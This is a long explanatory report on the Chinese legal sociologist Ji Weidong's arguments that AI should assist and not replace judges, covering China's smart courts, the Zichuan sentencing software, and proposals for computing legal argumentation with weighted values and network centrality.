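# Ji Weidong on artificial intelligence, law and governance

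## Who is Ji Weidong, and what part does Ji play in Shanghai's AI law research?

Ji Weidong (季卫东, born 1957) is a Chinese sociologist of law at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who writes about artificial intelligence in the courts and how states should govern AI. Ji argues that computers may assist judges but must leave the parties room to argue their case, and that fair procedure should limit the power of algorithms. Ji also heads or advises several bodies that work on AI and law, most of them in Shanghai.

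According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's official profile, *Ji Weidong*, Ji took a law degree at Peking University in 1983, then a master's degree (1987) and a doctorate (1993) at Kyoto University. Ji began teaching at Kobe University in 1990 and became a full professor there in 1996, according to an older biography, Coursera's *JI Weidong 季 卫东*. Ji spent 1991–92 as a visiting scholar at Stanford Law School, returned to China in 2008 and served as dean of the Shanghai Jiao Tong law school until 2018.

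Ji's theory of law centres on procedure, meaning the steps a court or an official must go through before deciding. Ji developed the theory well before the current interest in AI, and Ji's case against automated judging applies it. In a long 1993 essay on the meaning of legal procedure, Ji observed that the criminal codes of every Chinese dynasty fixed penalties so closely that judges had almost no latitude in sentencing. Ji understood the lawmakers' wish to prevent arbitrary judgments, but thought the codes suppressed choice along with caprice, whereas the value of procedure lies in restraining caprice while preserving choice. Ji added that if computers had existed at the time, China's ancestors might have designed software for automatic sentencing. Ji (2021), in *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, quotes this passage and admits to not having expected that someone would build such software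 little more than a decade later.

### Legal expert systems and smart courts

The software Ji had in mind in 1993 was a legal expert system, a program that applies coded legal rules to the facts a user enters and returns a conclusion. Its knowledge base holds the rules, each in the form "if these requirements hold, this legal effect follows". Its inference engine compares the facts with the requirements, moves from one rule to the next when the result of the first is a condition of the second, and stops when it reaches an effect. A program for nationality law might take a person's date and place of birth and the parents' status as input, and then return "citizen" or "not a citizen". Machine-learning systems instead pick up patterns from large numbers of past cases, without anyone writing the rules down.

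Ji traces the research back to a 1970 article by Bruce Buchanan and Thomas Headrick on AI and legal reasoning, and describes TAXMAN, a program for corporate tax questions that Rutgers University developed in 1977, as the world's first legal expert system. Researchers at Imperial College London later built one for nationality law. In China, Gong Xiangrui and Li Keqiang (the future premier) published an article on the computerisation of legal work in 1983, and two years later postgraduate students at Peking University began a legal database that grew into one of the country's best known. In 1986 the national social science fund approved a project by two Shanghai scholars, Zhu Huarong and Xiao Kaiquan, on a computer system to help judges set sentences. In 1993 Zhao Tingguang of Wuhan University led work on a criminal law system that retrieved legal materials and helped to classify offences and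 set sentences. More than 100 courts, prosecutors' offices and law firms adopted it.

The broader term "smart court" covers the Chinese programme of running courts with digital files, online hearings, databases and AI tools. It is loosely defined because different courts use different technologies. The China Story's *Smart Courts* finds the clearest official definition in the national AI plan of 2017, which describes a data platform that joins trials, personnel, data applications, the publication of court information and live monitoring, and which promotes AI in work such as collecting evidence. Litigants may be able to file a case and attend the trial online. Some of the technology is modest. University of Cologne's *Smart Courts* mentions robot guides in court service halls that save staff time by looking up the state of a case. Papagianneas (2021), in *Automation and Digitalization of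 Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, places China at the front of a worldwide move towards automated justice, which in other countries already includes automated decisions in small claims.

The programme grew out of an earlier drive to put computers into courts. The Supreme People's Court made information technology part of its first five-year reform outline in October 1999. Courts at all levels were to use computers for trial records, case documents, personnel and statistics by the end of 2001, and a network was to link the Supreme People's Court with the high and intermediate courts within three years. A national project for trial information followed in 2002, and in 2004 the Supreme People's Court set up what Ji calls the first "electronic and intelligent court". Ji explains the drive as a practical response to too few qualified judges, too little money for courts, spreading corruption,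 and inconsistent application of the law across courts. Computers offered a way to address these problems without decades of building and hiring.

Ji distinguishes three uses that the reformers expected from the technology: helping judges and lawyers obtain and record material, letting court managers store data and follow trials in progress, and letting the public watch proceedings. Only the first helps with judging in the ordinary sense. The second is supervision of judges, and here Ji's account agrees with *China's Grand Design of People's Smart Courts*, which argues that the push for new technology came from the party-state and not from the courts. In its account, Chinese courts use AI both to strengthen hierarchical control and to improve the formal quality of law. The same systems give superiors control over judges who keep their jobs, which a debate about whether machines should replace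 judges can easily miss.

### The institutions around Ji

Ji is president of the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which studies the relation between law and society. The institute took up AI through the Center for Artificial Intelligence Governance and Law, which it set up with the university's Artificial Intelligence Institute and which Ji directs. The university's account of the centre's opening lists five research directions: AI governance, legal AI, legal applications of big data, network and data security, and the governance of data through institutions. It names Cheng Jinhua, Zheng Ge, Jin Yaohui and He Yuan among the core members. Two of the five directions concern AI as a tool for lawyers, and the other three concern the regulation of technology. Ji's own writing divides in roughly the same way.

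Ji also chairs the computational law group of the China Computer Federation, the national society of computer scientists. Computational law attempts to put legal rules, documents and arguments into a form that software can process. The English profile calls the group an "association", but the Chinese version, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *季卫东*, identifies it as a branch of the federation. Ji is also a consultant to the expert committee of Shanghai's national pilot zone for new-generation AI. The central government designates such zones so that cities can try out AI applications together with the policies for them. The profile does not connect any particular report or rule with Ji's consulting role, so any influence on Shanghai's policy is guesswork.

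Ji co-chairs the board of the Global AI Network, which United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching arm, launched at a conference in Macau in 2024. According to UNU's *Why AI Governance is a Marathon*, the network brings together members from different regions and disciplines to support the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreement on digital cooperation. The network is a platform for discussion and joint work and has no regulatory power. UNU presents Ji's ideas in a series that carries a notice that the views are the contributors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN or the university.

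Judging by the official profile, this work has mainly produced books. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists thirteen, and the four whose titles concern digital technology all date from 2020 or later. Ji edited three of these and wrote the fourth. The profile does not credit any of them to the AI centre, gives no founding date for the centre or the institute, and lists no research reports, so it is hard to separate the centre's output from Ji's own. Ji is also the founder and editor-in-chief of the *Asian Journal of Law and Society*, which published the 2021 article on judicial power in a group of papers on law and AI in Asia.

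### The World AI Conference

Shanghai's most visible event on AI and law belongs to a different circle. The World AI Conference, an annual gathering of industry and government in the city, has included a meeting on law since 2018. The first meeting issued the Shanghai Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and the Future Rule of Law Construction, which made 14 proposals in four areas: a conceptual framework, legal support for AI development, teaching and research, and international cooperation. The meeting took the name Rule of Law Forum in 2019. Cui Yadong gives this history in *Blue Book on AI and Rule of Law in the World (2022)*, the English edition of a yearbook that the Shanghai Law Society, the city's association of legal scholars and practitioners, began preparing in 2019, when Cui was its president.

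The yearbook collects policies, laws, research and court cases on AI from China and abroad, and scores the development of AI law with its own index. Shanghai's government included the yearbook in its plan to make the city a leading centre for AI. According to Jiemian News's *WAIC现场专访乔宝杰* (2026), an interview from the conference floor, the 2026 edition came out around that year's conference and counts 183,474 AI-related court cases in China, a marked rise on the year before.

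Ji has a formal tie to this circle as president of the Shanghai Law Society's branch for the sociology of law. The society's main partners for the yearbook are a Tsinghua University research institute and two other Shanghai universities, and Ji is neither on the editorial committee of the 2022 volume nor among its writers. NetEase's *2024世界人工智能大会法治论坛*, the full agenda of the 2024 forum, lists the hosts, speakers, panellists and presenters, and Ji is not among them. The theme that year was humanoid robots, and the society issued guidelines for governing them at the forum. Ji's university profile lists no post at the conference either, though it is detailed enough to include a past seat on a World Economic Forum council. Ji may have given a lecture or joined a panel in another year, but these sources give no ground for calling Ji an organiser of the conference or a regular speaker there.

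Ji's appearances at other events are better documented. Ji gave a keynote at Tech Week Shanghai in 2026 on why AI governance needs decades of institution-building, and UNU devoted the first post in its network's series to that speech. The post's references also list a keynote by Ji at a global data week the same year. In Shanghai's AI law research, Ji's documented role is as a theorist who runs a university centre and edits other people's work. The Shanghai Law Society, with its forum and yearbook, is the city's public convenor.

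### Main writings on AI

Ji's writing on AI starts with the courts, then turns to data and virtual worlds, and then to AI agents and international governance. Chinese titles below are translated into English.

- 2018: "The Change of Judicial Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (人工智能时代的司法权之变), an article on what computers do to the role of the judge.
- 2019: "Legal Argumentation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (人工智能时代的法律议论), an article on how far software could represent the exchange of arguments in a case.
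- 2020: *Legal Changes in the AI Era*, an edited volume.
- 2021: "The Change of Judicial Power in China in the Era of Artificial Intelligence", which takes up the theme of the 2018 article for readers of English.
- 2023: *The Order of the Metaverse*, a book on virtual people, crypto assets and legal innovation.
- 2024: *Computational Law and Data Ethics* and *Information and Legal Reasoning in AIoT*, two edited volumes. "AIoT" stands for AI combined with networks of connected devices.
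- 2025: *Procedure and Argumentation: The Essence of Modern Rule of Law*, a book whose title joins the subject of the 1993 essay to that of the 2019 article.
- May 2026: "Why AI Governance is a Marathon", UNU's account of the Tech Week keynote, in UNU's words more than Ji's.
- June 2026: Ji's Caixin essay *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭* (2026), on the complexity of governing AI agents, programs that choose and use tools to carry out tasks. It calls for legislation specific to them.

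## Why does Ji hold that AI should assist judges and not replace them?

In *The Change of Judicial Power in China in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Chinese in 2018 and in English in 2021, Ji strongly supports software that shortens a judge's search for materials or catches an omission. Ji objects when a court requires judges to base their decisions on the software's output, or lets the software write the judgment. Some of Ji's reasons concern the programs of the time and are now dated, but others concern the purpose of a trial and don't depend on how good the programs are.

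### The sentencing software in Zichuan

Ji's main example comes from the Zichuan District Court in Zibo, Shandong province. A Beijing software company began working with the court in 2003 on a program to help set prison terms, according to Reuters' *Justice at the click of a mouse in China* (2006). Judges entered the details of a case and the program produced a sentence. It covered about 100 crimes, including robbery, rape, murder and state security offences, and its developer, Qin Ye, said it set standard terms for even subtle distinctions between cases of the same crime. The court tested it for two years and used it in more than 1,500 cases. Ji also mentions the court's written sentencing rules, which the English translation describes as covering "hundreds" of common crimes. That is probably a mistake for "a hundred", which would match Reuters' figure. In 2006 Shandong moved to extend the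 software to other courts, and media around the world reported the story.

Ji calls this the most radical form that judicial AI had taken in China. Formally, it still only assisted judges. AFP's *Software Does The Job Quicker For Chinese Judges* (2006) reported that judges could still decide the sentence themselves when they saw particular circumstances in a case. How often they did so is unknown, and committees of judges and party officials often decided rulings anyway.

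The court's president, Wang Jiandong, defended the software by arguing that judges in a rural, mountainous district were often poorly trained and often abused their discretion, and that the program was a way of making institutions restrain people. The chief judge, Wang Hongmei, said it could prevent abuses caused by corruption or insufficient training. Ji thinks the effort deserves credit because the software held trials closer to a common professional standard and pushed courts to compare facts with legal requirements precisely, with less room for emotion and ambiguity.

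Lawyers abroad were alarmed by judgments at the click of a mouse, but China accepted the idea readily. To explain why, Ji returns to the 1993 remark about the old penal codes, which left judges almost no discretion. People used to an exact penalty for each offence could see the program as a better version of something familiar. A more immediate cause was that confidence in the courts had been badly shaken by corruption, miscarriages of justice and "yin and yang" judgments, in which a true and a false judgment with different conclusions existed side by side. Judges and litigants hoped that technology would bring transparency to what Ji calls the black box of discretion.

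The appeal to tradition is the weaker half of this explanation. Reuters reported that some Chinese newspapers called the software a farce that exposed the court's laziness and would do nothing about corruption, and Ji notes that a Beijing newspaper had already set off a controversy about it in 2004. Countries without imperial codes can also want such tools. Chen and Li (2020), in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, note that some American state courts consider machine predictions of reoffending in sentencing. For the later wave of automation, from 2013 to 2022, the Leiden dissertation *Smart courts, smart justice?* offers a different ideological source, the Marxist-Leninist belief that technology can turn the administration of justice into a real science. Distrust of local judges explains Zichuan's use of the software well enough without either tradition or Marxist-Leninist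 ideology.

### What the software leaves out

Ji first criticizes legal expert systems. These programs can run a syllogism and compare a case with stored ones, but their design rests on the assumption that law consists of its text. Judges also consider rights, human feeling, public policy and the balance of interests, and the text rarely states how much each should count.

The difficulty is greatest when two valid rules conflict. A judge then needs a meta-rule to determine which takes priority, and Ji holds that software cannot properly represent meta-rules. The English translation is nearly unreadable here (it refers to "the order of the pros and cons of effective specification"). Ji explains the point more clearly in a 2019 article on legal argumentation, written in Chinese, which argues that a computer cannot decide which of several valid norms to apply first or make value judgments.

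Suppose one rule ties the penalty for theft to the value of the goods, and another allows leniency for someone who stole out of desperate need. A program can combine the two once somebody has set their weights, but it cannot determine whether those weights suit the defendant in front of the judge. Ji's objection is too strong as a general claim about software, because programmers can easily code a simple meta-rule such as "a specific law prevails over a general one", and Ji later looked for ways to compute harder ones. The objection still holds on timing, because somebody has to settle the priorities before the hearing, even though the parties might have wanted to argue about them there.

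Standard inputs also leave out local knowledge, such as how a village divides water or what a loan between cousins implies, which may decide what outcome is fair. Ji adds that much of this knowledge is tacit. Judges use it but can't spell it out, so nobody can enter it into a form. Ji sees this as a limit of AI trials. Wang Jiandong could have answered that relying on "local knowledge" also lets in favours and prejudice, and that a program that ignores context excludes both. Ji doesn't explain in the article how judges could use local knowledge without letting in favours and prejudice.

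Ji also sees the state of Chinese law as an obstacle to replacing judges. Statutes are brief and often read like slogans. They use different words, such as "should" and "must", for the same kind of obligation. Terms like "reasonable" and "predictable" are important in legal reasoning but have no clear definition, and administrative and local rules often contradict each other. In the English text, the conclusion is that all this is "suitable for computer processing", which must be a mistranslation, since every item in the passage is an obstacle to such processing. Ji also worries that these problems could become permanent. If courts encode their dialogue with the outside world in software now, judges may never develop the skills of interpretation needed to correct them.

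Ji's last complaint is about the software's databases. Research on legal reasoning was thin in China, and a program built from statutes and a few explanatory rules could fall into useless loops or run meaningless searches. If the maintainers forget to update one definition when the law changes, the error spreads to everything linked to it. Ji cites a 2015 survey by the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court in which about 62% of judges said that case information was not entered accurately enough, and 43% said that its collection was poorly targeted and slow to follow new law. Some courts also falsified data to improve their performance figures. *我国司法人工智能建设的问题与应对* (2018), a Chinese article on the problems of building judicial AI, adds that police, prosecutors and courts kept separate databases and could not freely share them because of confidentiality, so they investigated the same case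 repeatedly.

Bad data remains a problem for any system that learns from past cases, but loops and small vocabularies are limitations of rule-based programs. Ji's forecast is also out of date. In October 2017 Ji discussed AI and justice with engineers and lawyers at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, and reports that everyone there thought automatically generated judgments impossible in the foreseeable future. Chinese courts now have systems that draft whole judgments. The case against automated judging would therefore be weak if it rested on what software cannot write.

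### Why a reference text becomes a decision

Ji's argument rests largely on why anyone should accept a court's ruling as final. Judges have unusual privileges. They answer only to the law, have the last word on its application, and hold secure posts with some immunity. Ji justifies these privileges by the conditions under which judges work. The state selects judges strictly, and trials are open. Every decision must follow adversarial debate and proof, judges must give legal reasons for it, and the parties can usually appeal.

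Ji holds that a final judgment can end a dispute because any view could compete on equal terms and the winning one proved more persuasive than its rivals. Ji requires the winning view to be free of internal contradiction and to reflect the values that a society most widely shares. Ji sees the rule of law as fundamentally a matter of persuasion, for which coercion is no substitute. A program that always produced the right sentence would still fail this standard if nobody had to answer the losing side's arguments.

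Ji accepts that the machine's draft is formally only a reference, which the judge reviews and corrects, but predicts that judges will sooner or later rely heavily on it. The number of cases was growing at double-digit rates each year, the law sets deadlines for trials, and people tend to take the easier course. Ji's whole argument depends on this prediction, because if judges kept reviewing and correcting the drafts, a court could use drafting software indefinitely and the software would still only be assisting them.

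If the prediction holds, it becomes unclear who is responsible for a judgment. The company that processes the data shares in the decision, and a judge who followed the software can blame it. Ji wanted the laws on courts and judges, then under revision, to state clearly who decides a case and to define the duties of judicial assistants, data departments and outside contractors. A system trained on past judgments also repeats their mistakes and discourages the unusual rulings through which courts recognise new rights. Ji calls big data and AI the "guillotine" of court debate, because lawyers have little reason to argue well if the result depends on the software.

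### The paradox of algorithmic dictatorship

Ji calls the end state algorithmic dictatorship, in which algorithms fix decisions in advance and those affected can neither inspect nor contest them. In the 2019 article, Ji presents this as a paradox, crediting the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Chinese political scientist Gao Qiqi. Courts bring in AI to remove subjective influences from legal interpretation and argument. But the algorithm then settles in advance more and more of the questions that the parties could have argued about and the judge could have weighed, so the argument itself disappears. Because nobody in the courtroom can see how the algorithm works, the trial jumps from absolute objectivity to absolute subjectivity, leaving a litigant who receives a result without reasons in much the same position as one who faces a ruler's whim.

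Ji concludes that a program is subjective because nobody can inspect it. An opaque process might be merely erratic, with no will behind it, but the conclusion follows if the program contains hidden human choices, such as which past cases to learn from or how much a confession should count. In practice it does contain such choices. Ji's argument is therefore more about concealment than computing, and much of it would not apply to a program whose choices the parties could examine and dispute.

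Ji said of Zichuan that a human judge's mind is a black box too, but a judge has to publish reasons, and an appeal court can overturn the decision. The 2019 article adds a difference of scale. Statistics from many cases can correct one judge's bias but preserve any bias that the whole system shares.

### What AI does in Chinese courts now

The formal rule matches Ji's position. In a December 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court stated that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes, that its output is for reference only, and that the judge bears the responsibility.

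In practice, however, courts use tools that put judges under pressure to conform. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, describes three of them, drawing on fieldwork and court documents. Judges must search for similar cases before ruling, and internal court authorities often define what counts as similar. Deviation alerts warn when a draft judgment departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and the judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before continuing. Drafting systems, which are still experimental but spreading quickly, use templates to produce an entire opinion, including the facts, reasoning and verdict. Judges at one court in Jiangsu called the result "multiple-choice justice".

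This is close to what Ji predicted, including the order in which judges reason. Luo finds that they start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. Litigants report that keyword-based filing systems may reject an unusual claim before any judge sees it. Luo gives no figures for how many courts use each tool or how often judges depart from a recommendation, so the extent of the change is hard to assess.

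Ji expected tired judges to drift into dependence on AI, but in Luo's account their superiors push them into it. One provincial high court described the shift as going from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". In *被敞视的法官* ("The judge under constant view"), Fan Chuanming (2025), who teaches at Ji's law school, similarly argues that digital systems have turned the supervision of judges from checks before and after a case into continuous monitoring at every step. Fan compares this to the panopticon, a prison laid out so that a guard can see every inmate at any time. Judges follow procedure more closely as a result, but rulings become uniform in a formal way, partly because the courts' staff assessments reward standardisation. Ji had invoked Michel Foucault, the theorist who made the panopticon famous, when describing the court computers of the late 1990s. But in his argument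 about drafts and data companies, Ji says little about court presidents, who on Fan's and Luo's evidence matter at least as much as the software.

Benjamin Chen was more sceptical about the technology in an earlier assessment, Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* (2021). Chen said that judges' feedback on the tools had generally not been very positive. Programs found cases of the right broad type, but they were not close enough to help, and Chen thought the courts' achievements in AI were somewhat overblown. The assessment predates the current generation of language models, but it suggests that some of the early pressure to conform came from tools that judges did not find useful.

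Benjamin Liebman of Columbia Law School, who has studied AI in Chinese courts with several co-authors, describes how Ji's point about meta-rules applies in China. Courts there are supposed to consider the risk of social unrest and the needs of weaker parties, Liebman told Wang in *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts*, and it is hard to see how an algorithm could take these into account. Policy also changes, as when the harsh anti-crime campaigns of the 1990s gave way by 2007 to fewer and more cautious executions, and someone would have to write any such change into the program. Liebman expects AI to be most useful in routine cases, which were already fairly standard and where courts need it least. He also observes that black-box systems shift power to whoever writes the algorithm, and that China lacks the independent media and civil society groups that scrutinise such software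 in the United States.

### Whom do litigants trust?

If Ji is right about persuasion, people should be reluctant to accept a result from a machine. Chen and Li's study comes closest to testing this. In early 2020 they surveyed 1,050 Chinese internet users through the survey firm Qualtrics. Of these, 93% were urban and fewer than 4% were aged 50 or over. Around the same time, they interviewed 114 randomly chosen clients of a legal aid clinic in Shanghai. Almost 88% of the internet users expected big data and machine learning to make legal outcomes more determinate. When asked whom they would believe if an algorithm and a lawyer disagreed, 56% chose the lawyer, 26% chose the algorithm and 18% were undecided. Among the clinic clients, 49 chose the lawyer, 20 chose the software and 34 were uncertain.

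The comparison was with a lawyer's advice, not a judge's ruling, so the numbers are weak evidence of whether people would accept an automated judgment. The reasons people gave are more useful. One woman preferred the lawyer because a lawyer "is two-way and communicates", which sums up Ji's view. Others trusted the software because lawyers can be bought, and an elderly woman trusted it because she believed that the state had developed it. Her answer is awkward for Ji, since it suggests that people can accept a program because of the authority behind it, without being persuaded of anything.

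### The case for automation

Supporters of automation can fairly object that Ji compares the machine with an ideal trial. For a defendant in Zichuan in 2003, the alternative to software was quite possibly an overworked judge with little training, in a system where connections counted, rather than a searching debate before a learned judge. Two defendants who have done the same thing should not get different sentences because they came before different judges, and software is good at preventing that. Cui (2017), then president of Shanghai's high court, made the official case in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, whose title summarizes it fairly.

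Chinese scholars who accept much of this still mostly agree with Ji that AI should assist judges and not replace them. Ma Changshan, in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*, a study of how AI reshapes the courts, credits AI with real gains in efficiency and formal justice but doubts that it can deliver substantive justice in hard cases. Shuai Yinan (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, finds that assistance systems can guide procedure and standardise decisions but run into trouble with complex, controversial or novel cases. On sentencing, Wang Yijue (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, warns that a precise prediction is not necessarily a just sentence and that technology meant to assist may come to dominate. None of them answers the supporters' point about routine cases, which involve most defendants.

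A sentencing information system, which is a more modest tool, may be a better answer. Cai Xilei's *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* (2023) examines such systems in Canada, Australia, Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, Ireland, Israel and elsewhere. Before deciding, a judge looks up the most similar past cases and sees which factors counted and how the sentences were distributed. Cai concludes that these systems did a good deal to make sentences consistent, and proposes one for China to supplement the written sentencing guidelines. Ji supports this kind of help, and it offers much of what Wang Jiandong and the Zichuan court wanted.

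The software for this would be much like the similar-case searches that Luo describes. In the courts Luo studied, however, judges who depart from the usual range have to satisfy the court's leadership in private. If they explained the departure in the published judgment instead, the parties could read the explanation and challenge it on appeal.

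## Can legal argument be computed?

Ji sees some role for computers in legal argument. In a 2019 article on legal argumentation in the law journal *Faxue Yanjiu*, Ji proposes that software could record the parties' arguments and put rough numbers on the values behind them. Ji describes no working system and takes most of the components from other scholars.

### Interpretation and argumentation

Ji uses "legal interpretation" to mean working out what a rule means and deducing a result from it. In the nineteenth-century version, the rule is the major premise of a syllogism, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. Computers handle this kind of deduction easily. The judgment gets its authority from the rule only if the deduction has a single right answer. If competent lawyers can deduce different results from the same text, the court needs another basis for choosing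 between them.

For Ji, that ground comes from legal argumentation (*falü yilun*), the open exchange of claims, reasons and rebuttals. Ji borrows four features of it from the Japanese legal philosopher Inoue Tatsuo. People argue only for claims that someone disputes, and only to those who dispute them. Anyone who objects must give reasons. Either side may appeal to beliefs that both hold. A conclusion is justified once nobody objects. In real trials the loser usually still objects when the judge rules, so this last condition is better read as an ideal for procedure than as a test of a judgment.

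Suppose a contract lets a supplier charge 1% a month on late invoices. A shop pays late for three years, and each time the supplier says not to worry about the charge. Then the supplier sues for all the charges. Interpretation quickly gives the answer that the shop owes the money, because the clause applies and the payments were late. Argumentation starts when the shop replies that the supplier can't go back on its word.

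Ji complains that research on judicial AI had concentrated on interpretation and paid too little attention to argumentation. This is a little unfair to HYPO, an American program that Ji describes mainly as a tool for finding similar cases. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) credits HYPO with distinguishing cases by their factual differences and exploring hypothetical ones, both of which lawyers do when they argue. Its successor, CATO, used "factors", which *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) defines as typical fact patterns that favour one side but can be outweighed. In a trade secrets case, for example, one factor is that outsiders could have worked out the secret from the product, and another is that the defendant actually did. Both programs needed people to encode a great deal of knowledge by hand.

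Ji names two key obstacles to going further. The first is the frame problem, the difficulty of telling a program which facts matter. Anyone can see that the colour of the shop's door has no bearing on the late charges, but a program without common sense cannot and, as Ji describes it, goes on generating possibilities without end. In *法律人工智能新范式*, a study of the two main designs for legal AI, Yu Chengfeng (2024) explains that programmers of rule-based software have to add "frame axioms" stating which rules are irrelevant to which others. These axioms pile up until they overburden the system.

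The second obstacle is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. A program can follow rules for processing the word "promise" without connecting it to anything that people do. Ji concluded that AI could handle single, fairly simple reasoning tasks but not the changeable, emotional and creative side of argument.

### From pleadings to meta-rules

Ji's proposal starts with a protocol for pleadings, a fixed set of moves that software can record. The protocol uses the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides an argument into a claim, the facts, a warrant connecting the two, backing for the warrant, a rebuttal, and a measure of how strongly the conclusion holds. In the supplier's case, the claim is that the shop owes the charges, and the facts are the payment dates. The warrant is the clause, the backing is the signed contract,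 and the rebuttal is the supplier's repeated assurances.

The moves come from Thomas Gordon's *The Pleadings Game* (1995), a computer model of civil pleading. A party can claim, concede, deny, withdraw, or put forward a rule, an argument or a rebuttal. The shop would concede the dates, deny the debt and cite the rule against contradicting oneself. The supplier could then dispute whether that rule is valid or whether it outranks the contract. Other rules allocate turns to speak and the burden of proof, which keeps the exchange from taking too much of the court's time. Such software could show a judge which points are still open without deciding any of them. It is the part of the proposal that best fits Ji's view of AI as an assistant.

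The parties also need accepted starting points, which lawyers call legal topics. Ji reproduces a catalogue of 64 by the German jurist Gerhard Struck (1971), in a table based on one by the Japanese scholar Hirata. Some would be easy to program, such as "a later law repeals an earlier one", "doubt favours the accused" and "if it cannot be divided, draw lots", which is almost an algorithm already. Others, such as "appropriateness", only name something to argue about. Ji admits that the catalogue is untidy and calls it a subjective hypothesis, but also says that the topics are basically worked-out forms of the American jurist Lon Fuller's eight standards for good law, such as publicity, clarity and stability. The article's examples link only 26 of the 64 topics to a standard.

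In the supplier's case, the shop can cite "reliance deserves protection", and the supplier can cite "what the law expressly provides is appropriate". The catalogue doesn't rank them, so Ji turns to meta-rules. For estoppel, the doctrine that stops people from contradicting what they led others to rely on, the article gives five, with credit to the Japanese scholar Nakano Teiichiro:

1. Apply estoppel if allowing the contradiction would cost the relying party more than forbidding it would cost the other side.
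2. Weaken it if the right in dispute has to follow the actual facts and not the balance between the parties.
3. Apply it more readily if the relying party would otherwise probably have no legal remedy.
4. Strengthen it if the earlier position lasted a long time.
5. Even if forbidding the contradiction would be very costly, lean towards the relying party if the other side had an improper purpose or was grossly at fault.

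The fourth rule helps the shop, which was given the same assurance for three years. The first is harder to apply because the charges are the same sum whichever side bears them. The comparison therefore depends on what else the shop lost by relying on the assurance, perhaps by paying other creditors first, and someone has to prove and value that loss. The rules are useful as a checklist, but they don't settle how much three years should count, or what to do if the second rule supports one side and the fourth supports the other.

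### Putting numbers on values

Hirata began working with mathematicians in 2006 on a "value function" for legal decisions. The function treats a value judgment as depending on two variables, the lawyer and the legal environment. Its operators are the basic principles of each kind of trial, which in civil cases are fairness, impartiality, speed and economy. Each operator evaluates the options by its own standard, and the function then combines the results. If the standards conflict, Hirata adds an order of priority. Ji proposes that the system multiply each value by a weight and choose the option with the highest total. The article cites Nitta Katsumi for this maximising approach.

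Ji's description fits a weighted sum, *V* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄, though Ji prints no formula. Each *s* is an option's score on one principle, and each *w* is that principle's weight. Suppose the shop asks for an adjournment to find a witness to the assurances. On invented scores out of ten, with the principles in the order above, adjourning gets 9, 7, 3 and 4, and refusing gets 5, 7, 8 and 8. With equal weights, refusing wins by 28 to 23. If fairness counts three times as much as each of the others, adjourning wins by 41 to 38, so the two sides would have to argue about how much weight fairness should get.

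Ji mentions the American researcher Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from people's comparisons of the criteria in pairs. The article's worked example instead takes the weights from a network in which each point is a legal topic and a line joins two topics that are logically or rhetorically related. A topic's weight is its centrality, a measure of how well connected it is.

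The example has six topics, here called A to F, and seven links: A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. The simplest measure is the number of links each topic has, and C ranks first with four. But a link to a well-connected topic should arguably count for more, so Ji uses a method by the sociologist Phillip Bonacich (1972). It replaces each topic's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores. F is linked to D and E, which have three links each, so F gets 3 + 3 = 6. C gets 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8, and D gets 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The method repeats this step until the ratios between the scores stop changing, then divides every score by the largest.

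| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After one reweighting | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| After two reweightings | 8 | 8 | 26 | 23 | 23 | 18 |
| Final scores in Ji's article | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Final scores, recalculated | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Ji leaves out the later rounds and ranks C third. The last row is this report's own calculation, and it puts C level with D and E. Once the proportions have settled, another round multiplies every score by the same number, λ. If C, D and E are each 1, then λA = λB = 1, because C is the only neighbour of A and of B. F's neighbours are D and E, so λF = 2. For C, λ = A + B + D + E = 2/λ + 2, which gives λ² = 2λ + 2 and λ = 1 + √3 ≈ 2.732. A and B are therefore 0.366 and F is 0.732. The scores of D's neighbours add up to 1 + 1 + 0.732 = 2.732,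 which matches λ, and so do those of E's neighbours. A connected network has only one solution, up to scale, in which every score is positive, so these are the final scores.

Ji's 0.89 matches 8/9, C's score relative to D's after one reweighting. The article seems to have combined one early value with five final ones. In the early rounds, D and E lead C by 9 to 8, then C leads by 26 to 23, then D and E lead again by 67 to 62, with the relative gap shrinking towards zero. Ji's remark that the method narrows the range between the highest and lowest scores still holds, but the demotion of C does not. A judge could not use the network to decide which of the three leading topics should prevail.

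### What a centrality score can mean

Even a correct score would be hard to use. A link in Ji's network shows only that two topics are related, so contradictory topics raise a topic's score as much as supporting ones do. CATO's factors avoid this problem because each favours a particular side. A principle that everyone accepts might also score low because nobody needs to discuss it.

Ji defends the approach by pointing to J. H. Fowler and colleagues (2007), who mapped the citations among 26,681 majority opinions of the US Supreme Court from 1791 to 2005 and checked the resulting rankings against common sense and other indicators. That is reasonable evidence that citations can measure a precedent's influence. But an influential precedent isn't necessarily correct, and a court still has to decide whether it should govern the case at hand.

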